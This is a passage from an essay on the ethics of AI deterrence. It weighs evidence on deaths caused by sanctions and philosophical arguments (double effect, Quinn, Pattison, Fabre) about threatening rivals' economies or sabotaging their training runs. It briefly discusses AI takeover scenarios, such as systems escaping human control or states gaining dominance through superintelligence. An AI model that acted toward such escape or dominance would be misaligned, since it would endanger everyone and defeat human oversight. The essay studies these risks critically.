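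The study's sanctioned countries probably include China, though this is an inference because the article's main text does not list them. Two billion people is hard to reach without China or India, and China is much more likely because the US and the EU have both had arms embargoes on it since 1989. The study's figure for the share of the world economy under unilateral sanctions, 24.7 per cent in 2010–22, also seems too high to leave China out.

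China, if included, makes a large difference to the total. About 10 million people die there each year, most of them old. If sanctions raised death rates at all ages by 2.1 log points, the estimate for people aged 60 to 80 under unilateral sanctions, China alone would account for about 210,000 of the 564,258 deaths. But the American restrictions on China in those years were narrow compared with the oil and banking sanctions on Iran, and it is hard to see how they could have killed so many people. The equation treats both sets of restrictions the same, because *S* is 1 for both countries.

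A very large country probably has much less influence on the estimated percentages than on the global death toll. Each country contributes one observation a year, so China's size gives it no extra weight. I therefore find the claim that sanctions tend to raise child mortality by several per cent much more credible than the death toll. The published interval for the toll reflects uncertainty about the size of the average effect, but not about whether that average applies to China.

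The total has since grown as people have repeated it. A peace researcher who opposes sanctions warns in TFF's *What Mearsheimer Gets Right — and Wrong — About 38 Million Sanctions Deaths* (2026) that the study does not show that tens of millions of people "died from U.S. sanctions". A sum of fifty years of such estimates also includes each year's errors about which countries to count.

### The UN, Iran and Venezuela

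Gutmann and colleagues, who also used entropy balancing, found that UN sanctions reduced life expectancy more than US sanctions did. In 98 less developed and newly industrialised countries from 1977 to 2012, an average episode of UN sanctions reduced it by 1.2 to 1.4 years, and an average episode of US sanctions by 0.4 to 0.5. Women lost more than men, and the losses grew the longer the sanctions lasted. In *Beyond national resilience*, a letter to *The Lancet Global Health*, Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the UN and US results conflict with the newer study, which found a strong effect for US sanctions and none for UN sanctions.

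The conflict is smaller than it looks, because UN sanctions are rarer and often coincide with wars, which makes their effects hard to isolate. The interval in the table runs from a large fall in child mortality to a rise of about 11 log points, which is greater than the estimate for sanctions in general. Rodríguez and colleagues say their results don't rule out a substantial effect, so their article doesn't show that a deterrent is safe if the Security Council approves it.

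Gutmann and colleagues also found that sanctions lowered life expectancy only when they came into force, not when they were just threatened. This suggests that an economic threat that works causes few or no deaths, much as Walzer thought people under nuclear deterrence could lead normal lives. The danger is that a threat fails and a government then carries it out.

Sanctions may not always cause a visible rise in deaths. Iran has lived under some of the longest and most extensive sanctions in the world, yet Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, sees no clear break in its life expectancy when sanctions tightened or eased. He doesn't conclude that they were harmless. A 20-year study he worked on found repeated problems with the supply and cost of medicine, and he thinks families and the health system may have absorbed much of the damage. *Sanctions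 are not a humane alternative to war*, an Al Jazeera article by researchers who also wrote a letter to *The Lancet*, goes further and says that the sanctions before 2015 "shattered Iran's health system".

Majdzadeh's observation is stronger evidence against high estimates than against low ones. A 3 or 4 per cent rise in death rates at all ages would probably lower life expectancy by less than half a year, which is easy to miss in a country where life expectancy is otherwise rising. A fall of 1.4 years would be more noticeable. Iran could therefore have suffered many thousands of extra deaths without any obvious change in the national trend.

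Economists disagree about what would have happened in Venezuela without sanctions. Santos, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles claim that sanctions made Venezuelans better off by restraining an authoritarian government. Rodríguez disputes this in *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis* (2026). The economy shrank by 6.7 per cent a year in the four years before the 2017 sanctions and by 23.5 per cent a year in the next four. His opponents argue that the collapse was already speeding up, and that outcomes were better than the earlier trend would have predicted.

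Growth fell from 1.3 per cent in 2013 to −17 per cent in 2016. Rodríguez calculates that if it had kept falling at the same pace, the economy would have been shrinking by 55 per cent a year by 2023. Income per person would have been $107, or 40 per cent of the level in Burundi, the poorest country in the world. No economy on record has been so poor, and he is right that this can't be a sensible baseline. However, his comparison of the years before and after sanctions doesn't prove that they caused all of the acceleration, because an economy that shrinks by 17 per cent in a year is already in deep trouble.

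Rodríguez counts 53 earlier peer-reviewed studies of sanctions and living conditions, 52 of which found harm. The agreement is impressive, but most of it concerns outcomes other than death, such as income, inequality or human rights. In a 2022 literature search, Rodríguez and colleagues found only four studies that dealt directly with mortality. Allen and Lektzian found no statistically significant effect on life expectancy, although Gutmann and colleagues criticise their method. Journals may also be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. Even so, severe sanctions on a poor country very likely cause some deaths.

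### What lost income does by itself

The *Lancet Global Health* study controls for income per person. This makes the countries easier to compare, but it could also hide some of the harm, since sanctions may kill people partly by making them poorer. The 8.4 log points therefore don't measure the effect of lost income. Lost income is the more relevant route to harm for most of the threats in MAIM, because a sabotaged data centre would not stop a hospital from importing insulin.

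Economists describe the link between income and mortality with an elasticity, the percentage change in mortality that goes with a 1 per cent rise in income. An elasticity of −0.3 for infant mortality means that it falls by about 0.3 per cent when income rises by 1 per cent. In *Wealthier is Healthier* (1996), the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers estimated that the long-run elasticity in developing countries is between −0.2 and −0.4. They argued that higher income causes lower infant mortality, and that the link doesn't arise merely because healthy people earn more.

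Take the country whose growth slowed from 4 to 3 per cent. After 25 years its income was about 21 per cent below the path it would have followed, or 21.5 per cent before rounding. Suppose that on the faster path 50,000 infants would have died that year, and that the elasticity is −0.3. The number of deaths on the slower path is

$$50{,}000 \times (1 - 0.215)^{-0.3} \approx 53{,}760$$

so about 3,760 more infants die. Pritchett and Summers's range gives the following results.

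| Elasticity | Increase in infant deaths | Extra deaths that year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.9% | about 2,480 |
| −0.3 | 7.5% | about 3,760 |
| −0.4 | 10.1% | about 5,070 |

A loss this large is plausible. An earlier study by Neuenkirch and Neumeier, which Gutmann and colleagues cite, found that UN sanctions reduce a country's output by 25 per cent and US sanctions by 13 per cent.

The 3,760 extra deaths occur in the last of the 25 years, when the income gap is widest. In the first year, income is only about 1 per cent below the faster path, and there are fewer than 150 extra deaths. If infant deaths on the faster path stayed at 50,000 a year, extra deaths would total about 48,000 over the 25 years. If income instead fell immediately, creating the full gap from the first year, the total would be about 94,000. These estimates assume that the long-run elasticity applies at once, which is doubtful,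 but a sudden fall would still cause more deaths than slower growth.

Infant mortality would still fall on the slower path, by about 20 per cent over the 25 years instead of 25 per cent if the elasticity is −0.3. An infant who dies on the slower path but would have lived on the faster one has lost more than part of an improvement, yet measuring harm against the past would show only the fall in mortality. The past therefore seems a much worse baseline when lives are lost than when the only loss is money.

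### Rich countries and recessions

The same percentage loss of income kills far fewer people in a rich country than in a poor one. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted life expectancy against national income and found that the curve rises steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones. An extra $500 a year can buy a poor family food, a mosquito net and a trip to a clinic, while a family that already has these things might spend it on a better phone. Gutmann and colleagues cite research on developing countries which found that economic slumps kill more infants where people are poorer and the slump is deeper. The effect was twice as large for girls as for boys, apparently because families short of money protect their sons first.

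In rich countries, deaths can fall during a recession. The economist Christopher Ruhm found in 2000 that when unemployment in an American state rose by one percentage point, its death rate fell by about half a per cent. People who lose their jobs drive less, so fewer of them die on the roads. But suicides rose when unemployment did.

However, a recession is a poor model for a deterrent that holds back growth for decades. *Is there a link between all-cause mortality and economic fluctuations?* uses data from 21 wealthy countries between 1960 and 2018 to study short-term and long-term effects separately, because they may be opposite. For example, people drive less in a downturn, which prevents some traffic deaths immediately, but if the government becomes too poor to build a hospital, more people die years later.

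For the United States, it is therefore quite possible that losing several years of AI-driven growth would cause hardly any deaths through lower income. China is harder to judge because it is richer than most of the countries in these studies but poorer than the United States, and its cities and villages differ greatly. An elasticity of −0.3 is probably too large for Shanghai but may not be for a poor rural county. The 50,000 infant deaths in the example are somewhat more than China has now.

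The people most at risk might live in neither of the rival countries. Losing a wage is far more dangerous for a Zambian miner whose copper goes to China than for most workers in Shanghai. Studies that look only at the country under sanctions miss deaths in countries that trade with it.

### Medicine that AI might have brought

Losing AI progress could also cause deaths in a way that losing ordinary income does not. Preston found that most of the rise in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s came from factors other than higher incomes. People in the 1960s lived longer than people in countries with the same income had in the 1930s, helped by advances such as antibiotics, vaccines and better public health. If advanced AI would bring comparable discoveries, a deterrent that delays it would also delay cures, and people would die waiting for them in rich countries as well as poor ones.

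The economist Charles Jones compares the benefits of AI with the danger of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest model, a society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year raises everyone's consumption at a rate *g* and brings a risk δ of killing everyone. The society should continue until

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, since they value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v(c)* rises until the gamble is no longer worth taking.

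Jones considers two annual risks of extinction from AI, 1 per cent and 2 per cent, which he calls "completely made up". If AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and the risk is 1 per cent, his model recommends running the AI until *v(c)* reaches 10. If people lose interest in additional money slowly, this takes 40 years, makes everyone about 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If they lose interest somewhat faster, it takes four and a half years and carries a 4 per cent chance. At an annual risk of 2 per cent, the model recommends never starting, because *g*/δ is 5 and a year of life is already worth 6.

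On most of these assumptions, higher consumption is a weak reason to risk everyone's life, which favours a deterrent that stops a truly dangerous project. Jones adds that people with very little might reasonably accept more risk, because they would gain more from becoming richer. A poor farmer could therefore find a deterrent much less attractive than the comfortable country imposing it does.

Medical advances change the calculation because they are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk. Extra years of life lose their value much more slowly than extra dollars do. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years and cares only about how long she lives. If AI would raise those 40 years to 60, she should accept up to a one-in-three chance that it kills her immediately, because a two-thirds chance of 60 years averages 40. Someone who also cares about the people who would never be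 born after an extinction should accept a far smaller risk.

The 20 extra years are an assumption, and estimates of the lives lost to a deterrent depend entirely on such assumptions. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of leading to treatments that save 500,000 lives a year, and sabotage delays them by two years. The expected loss is 100,000 lives. If the chance is 1 per cent, the loss is 10,000. If the chance is 10 per cent but another laboratory would make the same discoveries six months after the sabotaged one would have, the loss is 25,000. Even quickly designed drugs also need years of trials, and patients have to be able to afford them. Nobody has evidence to show which of these estimates is closest to the truth.

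These possible deaths deserve some weight, but less than the infant deaths near the Congolese mines, which researchers could count. Medical knowledge spreads, so an American government that delayed a Chinese cure for pancreatic cancer would also delay it for American patients. That would give it a reason for caution that it lacks when it blocks another country's medicine imports.

The amount of medical progress a deterrent delays also depends on which AI work it stops. If it stops only training runs in which AI systems design their own successors, researchers and doctors could keep using existing programs to look for drugs and read scans. But if the cures could come only from the kind of system that might escape human control, any deterrent that stopped the project would also block the cures.

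## Is the population's hardship the means of the threat or a side effect?

A deterrent that killed nobody could still wrong the people it made poorer if it used their poverty to control their government. The case for AI deterrence assumes that no such objection applies to threats against prosperity. Whether that is true depends on how the threat works. Leverage requires the population's hardship, but a disabling threat works whether or not anyone suffers.

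### Joy Gordon on sieges

Joy Gordon has made the best-known argument that sanctions use people in this way. Her main target is comprehensive sanctions, such as those on Iraq. In *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine, and the "Fearful Spectacle of the Civilian Dead"* (1999), she reasons roughly as follows:

1. Comprehensive sanctions do to a country what a siege does to a city.
2. A siege works by making civilians suffer, and so do comprehensive sanctions.
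3. The principle of double effect excuses harm to civilians only if the harm is a side effect and not a means.
4. Double effect therefore cannot excuse comprehensive sanctions.

An army that besieges a city keeps out food, water and fuel. The defending soldiers usually get most of what is left, so small children, the old and the sick tend to die first. Walzer, whom Gordon quotes, writes that the besieger hopes to win through "the fearful spectacle of the civilian dead" rather than by defeating the other army. Sanctions can also cut off a country's trade, without an army, but the comparison isn't exact because they usually exempt food and medicine in some form. Gordon says her objection would hold without the comparison, and she seems to be right, since the rest of the argument depends only on how sanctions work.

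The second premise matters most. Gordon thinks governments damage a country's economy to influence its leaders indirectly, because ordinary people might protest or rebel, or their suffering might make their rulers feel guilty. She points out that when sanctions fail, commentators often blame this on the sanctions being too loose to disrupt the economy, which suggests that disruption is the point. According to Elizabeth Ellis's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the most widely accepted account of how sanctions work. The sociologist Johan Galtung, for example, thought hardship would eventually split the leadership or turn the people against it, though at first it might unite them behind their government.

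Double effect is the principle that causing a harm is sometimes permissible as a side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. Gordon gives the example of a raid on a military base in which a stray bomb destroys a school half a mile away. The raid would have been just as successful if the bomb had missed the school. Comprehensive sanctions would fail if they left the economy undamaged, so the harm to civilians is, in her words, "necessary and instrumental". In *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999), she bases the same objection on Immanuel Kant's principle that human beings are ends in themselves, arguing that sanctions turn the suffering of innocent people into a means of persuasion.

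But not all sanctions work by making civilians suffer. Ellis distinguishes economic pressure, which is meant to change a government's mind, from the direct denial of resources, which is meant to leave it unable to act. During the Arab Spring, foreign governments froze Libyan state funds so that Colonel Gaddafi could not pay mercenaries. The freeze would have worked even if it had not affected a single Libyan household. Arms embargoes work the same way.

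Direct denial can still hurt a great many people. Suppose a government tries to ruin a rival's entire economy so that the rival cannot afford an army. The plan works by depriving the rival government of money, and the population's hardship is a side effect. This would still be wrong under Walzer's version of double effect, which requires attackers to reduce the harm they foresee as far as possible, even at some sacrifice to themselves. A government that ruins a whole economy to shrink the defence budget has not tried to do that.

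### Replies from Lopez and Ellis

George Lopez (1999), a scholar of peace studies, replied to Gordon in *More Ethical than Not* that sanctions are not unethical in themselves. He blamed their failures on unimaginative design and poor execution. He thought that sanctions should change what a country's leaders stand to gain and lose from a policy, and that governments were already learning to target them more precisely.

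This is a good reply if the leaders themselves bear the loss. Freezing a minister's foreign bank account gives him a reason to reconsider without making anyone else suffer. Closing the country's ports also changes what its leaders stand to lose, but it does so by harming everyone who depends on them. Gordon concedes the case of the bank account, since she exempts sanctions that affect only political and military leaders. The remaining dispute is over how many sanctions fit that description. Afronomicslaw, a website on international economic law, argues that governments have also used "targeted" sanctions to bankrupt states and cripple their infrastructure, so we can't assume that a sanction spares the population because it is called "targeted".

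Ellis objects to Gordon's framework instead. Just-war principles govern when people may shoot and bomb each other, which is normally wrong, whereas refusing to trade is normally permissible. Applying the principles to sanctions therefore gives strange results. One rule requires a reasonable chance of success. Suppose a country sells weapons to a neighbour that has begun to threaten it, and the neighbour could easily buy them elsewhere. An embargo would probably fail, so the rule would require the country to go on arming its enemy. Another rule allows only a legitimate authority to start a war. Applied to sanctions, it would have forbidden shoppers to boycott South African fruit under apartheid.

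Ellis's point about prevention matters most for AI. Orthodox just-war theory forbids a war to head off an attack that is not yet imminent. But a shopkeeper may refuse to sell a gun to a customer who talks of murder, even if no attack is imminent. A training run is not an attack, and the danger from it may be years away. On Ellis's view, chip controls might still be permissible, while a missile strike on the same project would have to satisfy all the rules of war. PRIO's *When Are Economic Sanctions Morally Justified?* keeps the just-war criteria and applies them to the sanctions on Russia, but it too finds the usual list of just causes too strict for sanctions.

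The complaint about using people still stands. Ellis herself says that sanctions that work through economic pressure in effect conscript the target country's citizens, who are expected to force their government to give in. Under a repressive government, a citizen who does what the sanctions push her to do may go to prison. Putting someone in that position would be serious whether or not sanctions count as war.

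### Quinn and a test for threats

A government could try to escape Gordon's argument by describing its intentions more narrowly, saying that it wants prices to rise but doesn't need any child to go hungry. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. A pilot who bombs homes to break a country's morale could likewise say that he only needs the residents to seem dead until the war is over. Accepting such descriptions would make double effect "limitlessly permissive", as McMahan (1994) writes in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*.

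Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, proposed a version meant to avoid this problem. It singles out cases where someone deliberately involves people in something to serve his purpose, and they are harmed as a result. The harm itself need not be useful to him. A government that empties a rival's shops so that shoppers will complain has deliberately involved the shoppers, even if it would prefer that none of them fell ill. Quinn thought such choices harder to justify because they presume that the victim "is available for one's purposes". McMahan criticises this version too, so the matter isn't settled, but Quinn's version fits economic sanctions better than the older one.

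Quinn also distinguished two ways of harming someone deliberately. Suppose a train is heading for a broken bridge. A man pushes a stranger onto the track so that the driver will see her and brake, and she breaks her leg. In another version, the stranger is leaning on the signal lever and won't move, so the man shoves her aside and she breaks her leg. He means to move her in both cases, but in the first he benefits from her presence and couldn't have stopped the train without her, while in the second he would have preferred that she not be there. Quinn called the first kind of harm opportunistic and the second eliminative, and he thought opportunistic harm was harder to justify.

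This suggests testing a threat to a country's economy by asking whether the threatening state would be content if carrying it out made nobody poorer. If so, the hardship is a side effect and the threat is a disabling one. If not, the state needs people to suffer the loss, and the threat is leverage.

Officials may not say honestly whether they intend the population's hardship, but their conduct gives some evidence. Suppose a measure disables the project it was meant to disable but barely harms the rival's economy. A government that wanted only to disable the project would have no reason to tighten the measure, so one that tightens it anyway probably wanted the hardship.

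The test covers only poverty, so a plan to assassinate the fifty engineers who could rebuild a ruined project would pass, even though it would kill them because they are obstacles. The test also doesn't measure how much harm a plan does, and a disabling attack can do more harm than leverage.

### A strike, chip controls, an embargo and Taiwan's chip plants

A strike on a single training site passes the test most clearly, because the attacker only needs the training run to end. If the strike killed technicians on the night shift, their deaths would also be a side effect, unless the attacker chose the hour in order to kill them.

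This doesn't mean a strike is always better than sanctions. A strike that doesn't use anyone's hardship could still kill five people, when an embargo that uses the hardship of millions might have killed no one. Many people would accept the embargo more easily if the hardship was mild, but would prefer the strike if the embargo was going to ruin the country for a decade. Pierce (1996), in *Just War Principles and Economic Sanctions*, argues that small military operations are sometimes preferable to sanctions because sanctions also hurt non-combatants severely. He was not writing about nuclear powers, though, and even a small operation between the United States and China might escalate.

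Chip controls also pass this test if they keep computing power from a dangerous project, or if the exporting country merely wants no part in the project. Noam Zohar argues for sanctions with the second motive against regimes that violate human rights. He says a state should keep its hands clean by refusing to supply the means for the violations. Whether the regime's subjects become poorer is irrelevant to that aim.

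But the same controls can also serve other purposes, including bargaining. If American officials wanted to slow China's growth so that their own country stayed richer, they would not be satisfied if nobody in China lost anything. Chinese losses would then be the goal itself, which is even harder to excuse under double effect than harm used as a means. Governments often have several purposes at once, so the same controls can pass the test as one official understands them and fail it as another does.

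A general trade embargo almost always fails this test. Grain and shoes aren't used to train AI models, so the usual reason to block them is that the population will suffer without them. An embargo meant to leave the government unable to pay for its AI programme would pass, but it would be a poor way to stop a project that needs specialised chips, and Walzer would ask why the state hadn't blocked the chips instead.

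The hardest case is the proposal in *Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by threatening to destroy the island's advanced chip plants. The target is an industry, as in most AI deterrents, but destroying it would not stop an invading army. The threat could deter China both by denying it the plants and by depriving its manufacturers of chips they now buy from Taiwan.

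Even if another country promised to replace every chip that Chinese manufacturers lost, the threat would still give China's leaders a reason not to invade if they mainly wanted control of the plants. No Chinese worker would need to suffer for it to work. However, Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before the island made advanced chips, and would probably still want it without them. If so, the threat would have to deter mainly through the damage to Chinese industry. To that extent, the proposal is a leverage threat, and the people it uses include factory workers in Shenzhen who have no say over an invasion.

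Carrying out the threat to destroy Taiwan's chip plants would also hurt people who are not citizens of China, the country it is meant to deter. Taiwanese engineers would lose their livelihoods and carmakers in Germany would run out of chips. Their losses would mostly be side effects, because the threat doesn't depend on China caring about them. Taiwan could defend destroying the plants by arguing that a country may burn its own crops to keep them from an invader. The United States could not use that defence if it destroyed the plants against Taiwan's wishes.

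### If losing the programme is not enough to deter

So far the disabling threats on MAIM's ladder look much better than sanctions. But Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that a purely disabling threat would deter anyone. They object that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having a rival sabotage it. If so, its government may as well continue and risk the sabotage.

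A simple model shows when this is true. Let *V* be what a state expects to gain if its project succeeds, *C* the cost of the project, *s* the probability that sabotage stops it and *P* any further penalty that comes with the sabotage. Racing pays on average if

$$(1-s)V - C - sP > 0$$

A state that halts gives up *V*, while a state that races and suffers sabotage loses both *V* and *C*. If *C* is small compared with *V*, the objection is correct that the two outcomes are nearly the same.

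Suppose the prize is worth $1,000 billion and the project costs $50 billion. Even if sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of working, the state still gains $50 billion on average by racing, so it goes ahead. Without a further penalty, the threat deters only if sabotage would work more than 95 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed about $56 billion to deter the state. These figures are invented, and a government that expected world dominance might value the prize much more highly, which would make a threat to disable the project even weaker.

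Hendrycks and Khoja reply that few states will invest in a project that will probably fail, especially once they add the cost of protecting it. In the example, if protection raised the cost from $50 billion to $120 billion, racing would lose $20 billion on average and the threat would work without a further penalty. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the state would buy that protection to make sabotage harder. If the protection also cut the chance of successful sabotage from 90 to 80 per cent, racing would again be profitable, gaining $80 billion on average.

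A disabling threat has another advantage, which the model leaves out. If the rival ignores the threat, the other state can carry it out and stop the run. If leverage fails, the run continues and the population is poorer. A state that could safely sabotage every dangerous run would hardly need to deter anyone. But repeated attacks between nuclear powers are not safe, so each government would much prefer that the other not attempt a dangerous run, which gives it a motive to increase the penalty.

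A state could threaten penalties that don't hold the population hostage, such as freezing the assets of the ministers and executives in charge. It could also threaten the rival's technological standing by warning that it will disable every site capable of a dangerous training run, not just the one in use. The rival would then fall behind countries that had not attempted such a run, which its leaders might mind a great deal even if nobody became poorer. But many of those sites would also do ordinary work for banks and hospitals. If the threatening state chose the sites whose loss would hurt most, it would be trying to cause hardship as well as disable a project.

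The easiest way to raise the penalty is to threaten things that have nothing to do with AI, such as ports, banks and the power supply of cities. These targets are large and hard to protect, and a government can't easily ignore their loss. A deterrent that starts as a plan to stop one project could therefore become a threat to the whole economy without anyone deciding to hold the population hostage. The objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doesn't prove that this has to happen, since nobody knows how reliable sabotage would be, but the less reliable it is, the more tempting these broader threats become.

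### Can leverage be justified?

The political theorist James Pattison argues in *The Morality of Sanctions* (2015) that sanctions may be better than both war and doing nothing. *Harming to Help?* (Baumert, 2018) describes Pattison's answer to the charge that sanctions intend harm. He separates an intention, the immediate goal of an act, from a motive, its ultimate goal. He thinks a state may intend that innocent people suffer and still act permissibly if its motive is to reduce harm overall. When Pattison discussed this with Baumert's class, students worried that good motives could justify terrible behaviour. He answered that the harm would have to be proportionate, but left the limits unclear.

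Pattison also denies that sanctions treat people as mere means, because a state can value their dignity while reluctantly accepting some harm to them. This is a better reply to the charge that sanctions show contempt for people than to the charge that sanctions use them, since the kidnapper who threatens a family's savings might also sincerely regret doing so. Pattison seems to show that a good enough purpose can outweigh the complaint about being used.

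Pattison's most damaging point against Gordon is that her objection exempts cases where the purpose is to prevent the deaths of innocent people. He says this exemption leaves the objection with almost no force, because harming innocent people without protecting others would usually be disproportionate anyway. He may be overstating this. Suppose a general steals an election without killing anyone, and foreign governments consider sanctions that would cost each citizen 2 per cent of her income for a year. Many people would call these sanctions proportionate, but Gordon's objection would still rule them out.

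Under this exemption, Gordon's objection may not apply to an embargo that would stop a training run with a real chance of producing a system that kills millions of people. If the run would only make the rival richer, her objection applies in full. So two governments might agree about the ethics of leverage but disagree about a particular threat, because only one of them thinks superintelligence is dangerous.

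Pattison adds that sanctions can distribute harm more fairly than the alternatives. They spread it over a whole population, whereas war burdens soldiers most and doing nothing can leave a persecuted minority to bear all of it. Sanctions meant to prevent an uncontrollable AI would also help protect the people under them, since the AI would endanger those people as much as anyone. They would be in a better position than people who suffer only for strangers abroad, though they might still ask why their government's rivals didn't bear more of the burden.

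Cécile Fabre gives a more detailed defence in her book *Economic Statecraft*. Hecht (2020), in a review of the book, finds three arguments in it:

- People whose business contributes to human rights violations have no right to carry on that business, so sanctions do not wrong them.
- People who don't contribute may still have to bear some of the cost, because they have duties to help the victims or to make amends to them.
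- People with no such duty, including innocent citizens of the target country, may have to bear costs because the alternative is worse.

Fabre is writing about human rights violations, and a race to superintelligence is not yet one. Her arguments extend to such a race only if recklessly endangering people's lives is enough like violating their rights. If so, a company that trains a reckless system is not wronged when its suppliers cut it off. But a rice farmer in the same country has not endangered anyone in this way, so only the arguments about duties to help and about the lesser evil could justify making him poorer.

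Even then, Fabre thinks governments should hold back when they can't tell whether sanctions will be proportionate, which is often the case, because it is usually worse to do wrongful harm than to allow it. Alternatively, they could use narrow sanctions against people when there is strong evidence that those people are making a significant contribution. Barry's review of *Economic Statecraft* objects that a state that lets its companies keep trading with a murderous regime may be helping the regime, not just failing to stop it, so holding back also risks doing harm.

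Barry's point strengthens the case for chip controls much more than the case for a general embargo. A country that sells advanced processors to a reckless laboratory is supplying the project and could share the blame for a disaster, which is hardly true of a country that sells rice. Fabre's caution also applies more strongly to AI than to most human rights abuses, because witnesses can often describe a massacre, while experts can't agree on whether a planned AI system would be dangerous.

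### Answering for a government's AI policy

Pattison's argument about fairness depends on who bears the loss. According to *Political effectiveness, negative externalities, and the ethics of economic sanctions*, opposition groups and marginalised people suffer disproportionately, while the elite and its supporters remain insulated. Sanctions may also encourage governments to become more repressive. The people who lose most are therefore often those who had the least to do with the policy, and some may have opposed it.

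AI could make this worse. A besieged city feeds its soldiers first, and a government determined to finish a training run would probably supply its data centre first. If an embargo caused an electricity shortage, the government could cut power to homes for several hours a day to keep the processors running, so the embargo might hurt the rest of the country before it slowed the AI project.

According to Ellis, Drew Christiansen and Gerard Powers defend some sanctions by arguing that a population can share responsibility for policies it supports or fails to oppose, at least in a democracy where opposition doesn't carry serious penalties. Their example is white South Africans under apartheid. In a brief remark that Pattison cites, McMahan makes the related suggestion that many adult civilians may have played enough of a part in an injustice to have no valid complaint about the hardship of sanctions,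 even though they have done nothing that would make it permissible to attack them.

Either idea is hard to apply to AI policy in an autocracy. A Chinese accountant can't vote out her government, and could be punished for organising a protest. She probably doesn't know which laboratory is training what, since companies and states keep such projects secret. She may use an AI program at work, but that contributes almost nothing to a race for superintelligence. Her part is smaller than that of menial workers at an arms company, and Barry notes that very large burdens could be disproportionate even for people like them, who play a small part in wrongdoing.

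Engineers who design the dangerous system know what it is for, and they could work on something else unless the state forces them to stay. Sanctions on these engineers, or on the ministers who order the project, can be justified without claiming that the whole population is guilty.

Citizens of a democracy are somewhat more answerable for what their government does. Americans can vote, protest and donate to campaigns, and their newspapers regularly report on AI companies. So if shared responsibility justifies threatening a population's prosperity, it justifies a Chinese threat against Americans more easily than an American threat against the Chinese. Few Americans who favour economic pressure on China would welcome that conclusion. Shared responsibility also wouldn't justify threatening everyone in the United States, because some Americans campaign against the race to superintelligence and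 about a fifth are children.

The better argument for making innocent people bear some hardship is that it may protect others, not that they are to blame. Pasternak and Stemplowska (2022), in *Are severe sanctions on Russia morally justified?*, accept that the sanctions may seriously harm ordinary Russians, who faced shortages, inflation and unemployment within weeks. They think the sanctions are justified if they have a chance of stopping the atrocities of war. Fabre similarly holds that people have a duty to accept moderate hardship to protect others' basic rights, whether or not they caused the danger, but not hardship that would leave them unable to lead a flourishing life.

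By that standard, the accountant might owe it to the rest of the world to forgo a pay rise, if doing so really helped to prevent a catastrophe. A farm worker who already struggles to pay for his daughter's school would owe much less, but an embargo would affect them both regardless of what each owes.

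## How much economic loss may a deterrent threaten?

The farm worker and the accountant may both owe the rest of the world some sacrifice, but not an unlimited one. Proportionality sets the limit by comparing the harm a threat would do with the good it would achieve. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, just-war theorists count only the good of achieving the just cause, such as stopping an attack, but they count harm to everyone, including people in neutral countries and in the state that acts. So if the United States sabotaged a Chinese AI project to prevent a catastrophe, higher profits for American AI companies would not help justify it, while layoffs at the project's foreign suppliers would count against it.

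### Self-defence against a bid for total power

Hendrycks and Khoja regard the threat of sabotage as self-defence and argue that it can be proportionate when a rival seeks complete power. They were answering a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which they quote as calling such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these words describe the bid for dominance better than the attempt to stop it.

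A threat can be unilateral and coercive without being wrong. A woman who raises a poker at a burglar acts alone and coerces him, and hardly anyone would object. The charge is more serious against someone who claims to be enforcing rules. Many philosophers think that law enforcement requires an impartial authority with the consent of those under it, and neither Washington nor Beijing could be that for the other. So it matters whether a rival's AI project really is something to defend against. Hendrycks and Khoja need four things to be true:

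1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate even nuclear-armed rivals, or would probably lose control of it.
2. The project under threat is likely to produce superintelligence.
3. Waiting for clearer evidence would mean losing the chance to stop it.
4. Sabotage would avert the danger, and nothing less harmful would.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes the claim about dominance in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed practically every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. The first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test beforehand. He points out that North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.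 By the same reasoning, faster growth would not let China conquer the United States, so its growth alone can't justify an attack on its economy as self-defence. But Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, and a nuclear arsenal would be little help against those.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, questions whether there would be an obvious threshold for an attack, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Hendrycks and Khoja name one, the point at which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with no human researchers. This threshold is clear in principle, but if a laboratory hands over its research to AI one task at a time, its rivals may not be able to tell when it has crossed it.

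Philosophers call an attack pre-emptive if it responds to an imminent threat and preventive if the threat is more distant. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan suggests that imminence may matter mainly as evidence. He imagines a patient who will be completely paralysed in about a week. An enemy has threatened to kill him then and has written detailed plans in a diary, but the police don't believe the patient and he has nowhere else to go. Killing the enemy now seems justified, although no attack is imminent. In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, Vergara likewise argues that pre-emption differs from prevention in how certain an unjust attack is, not how soon it will come.

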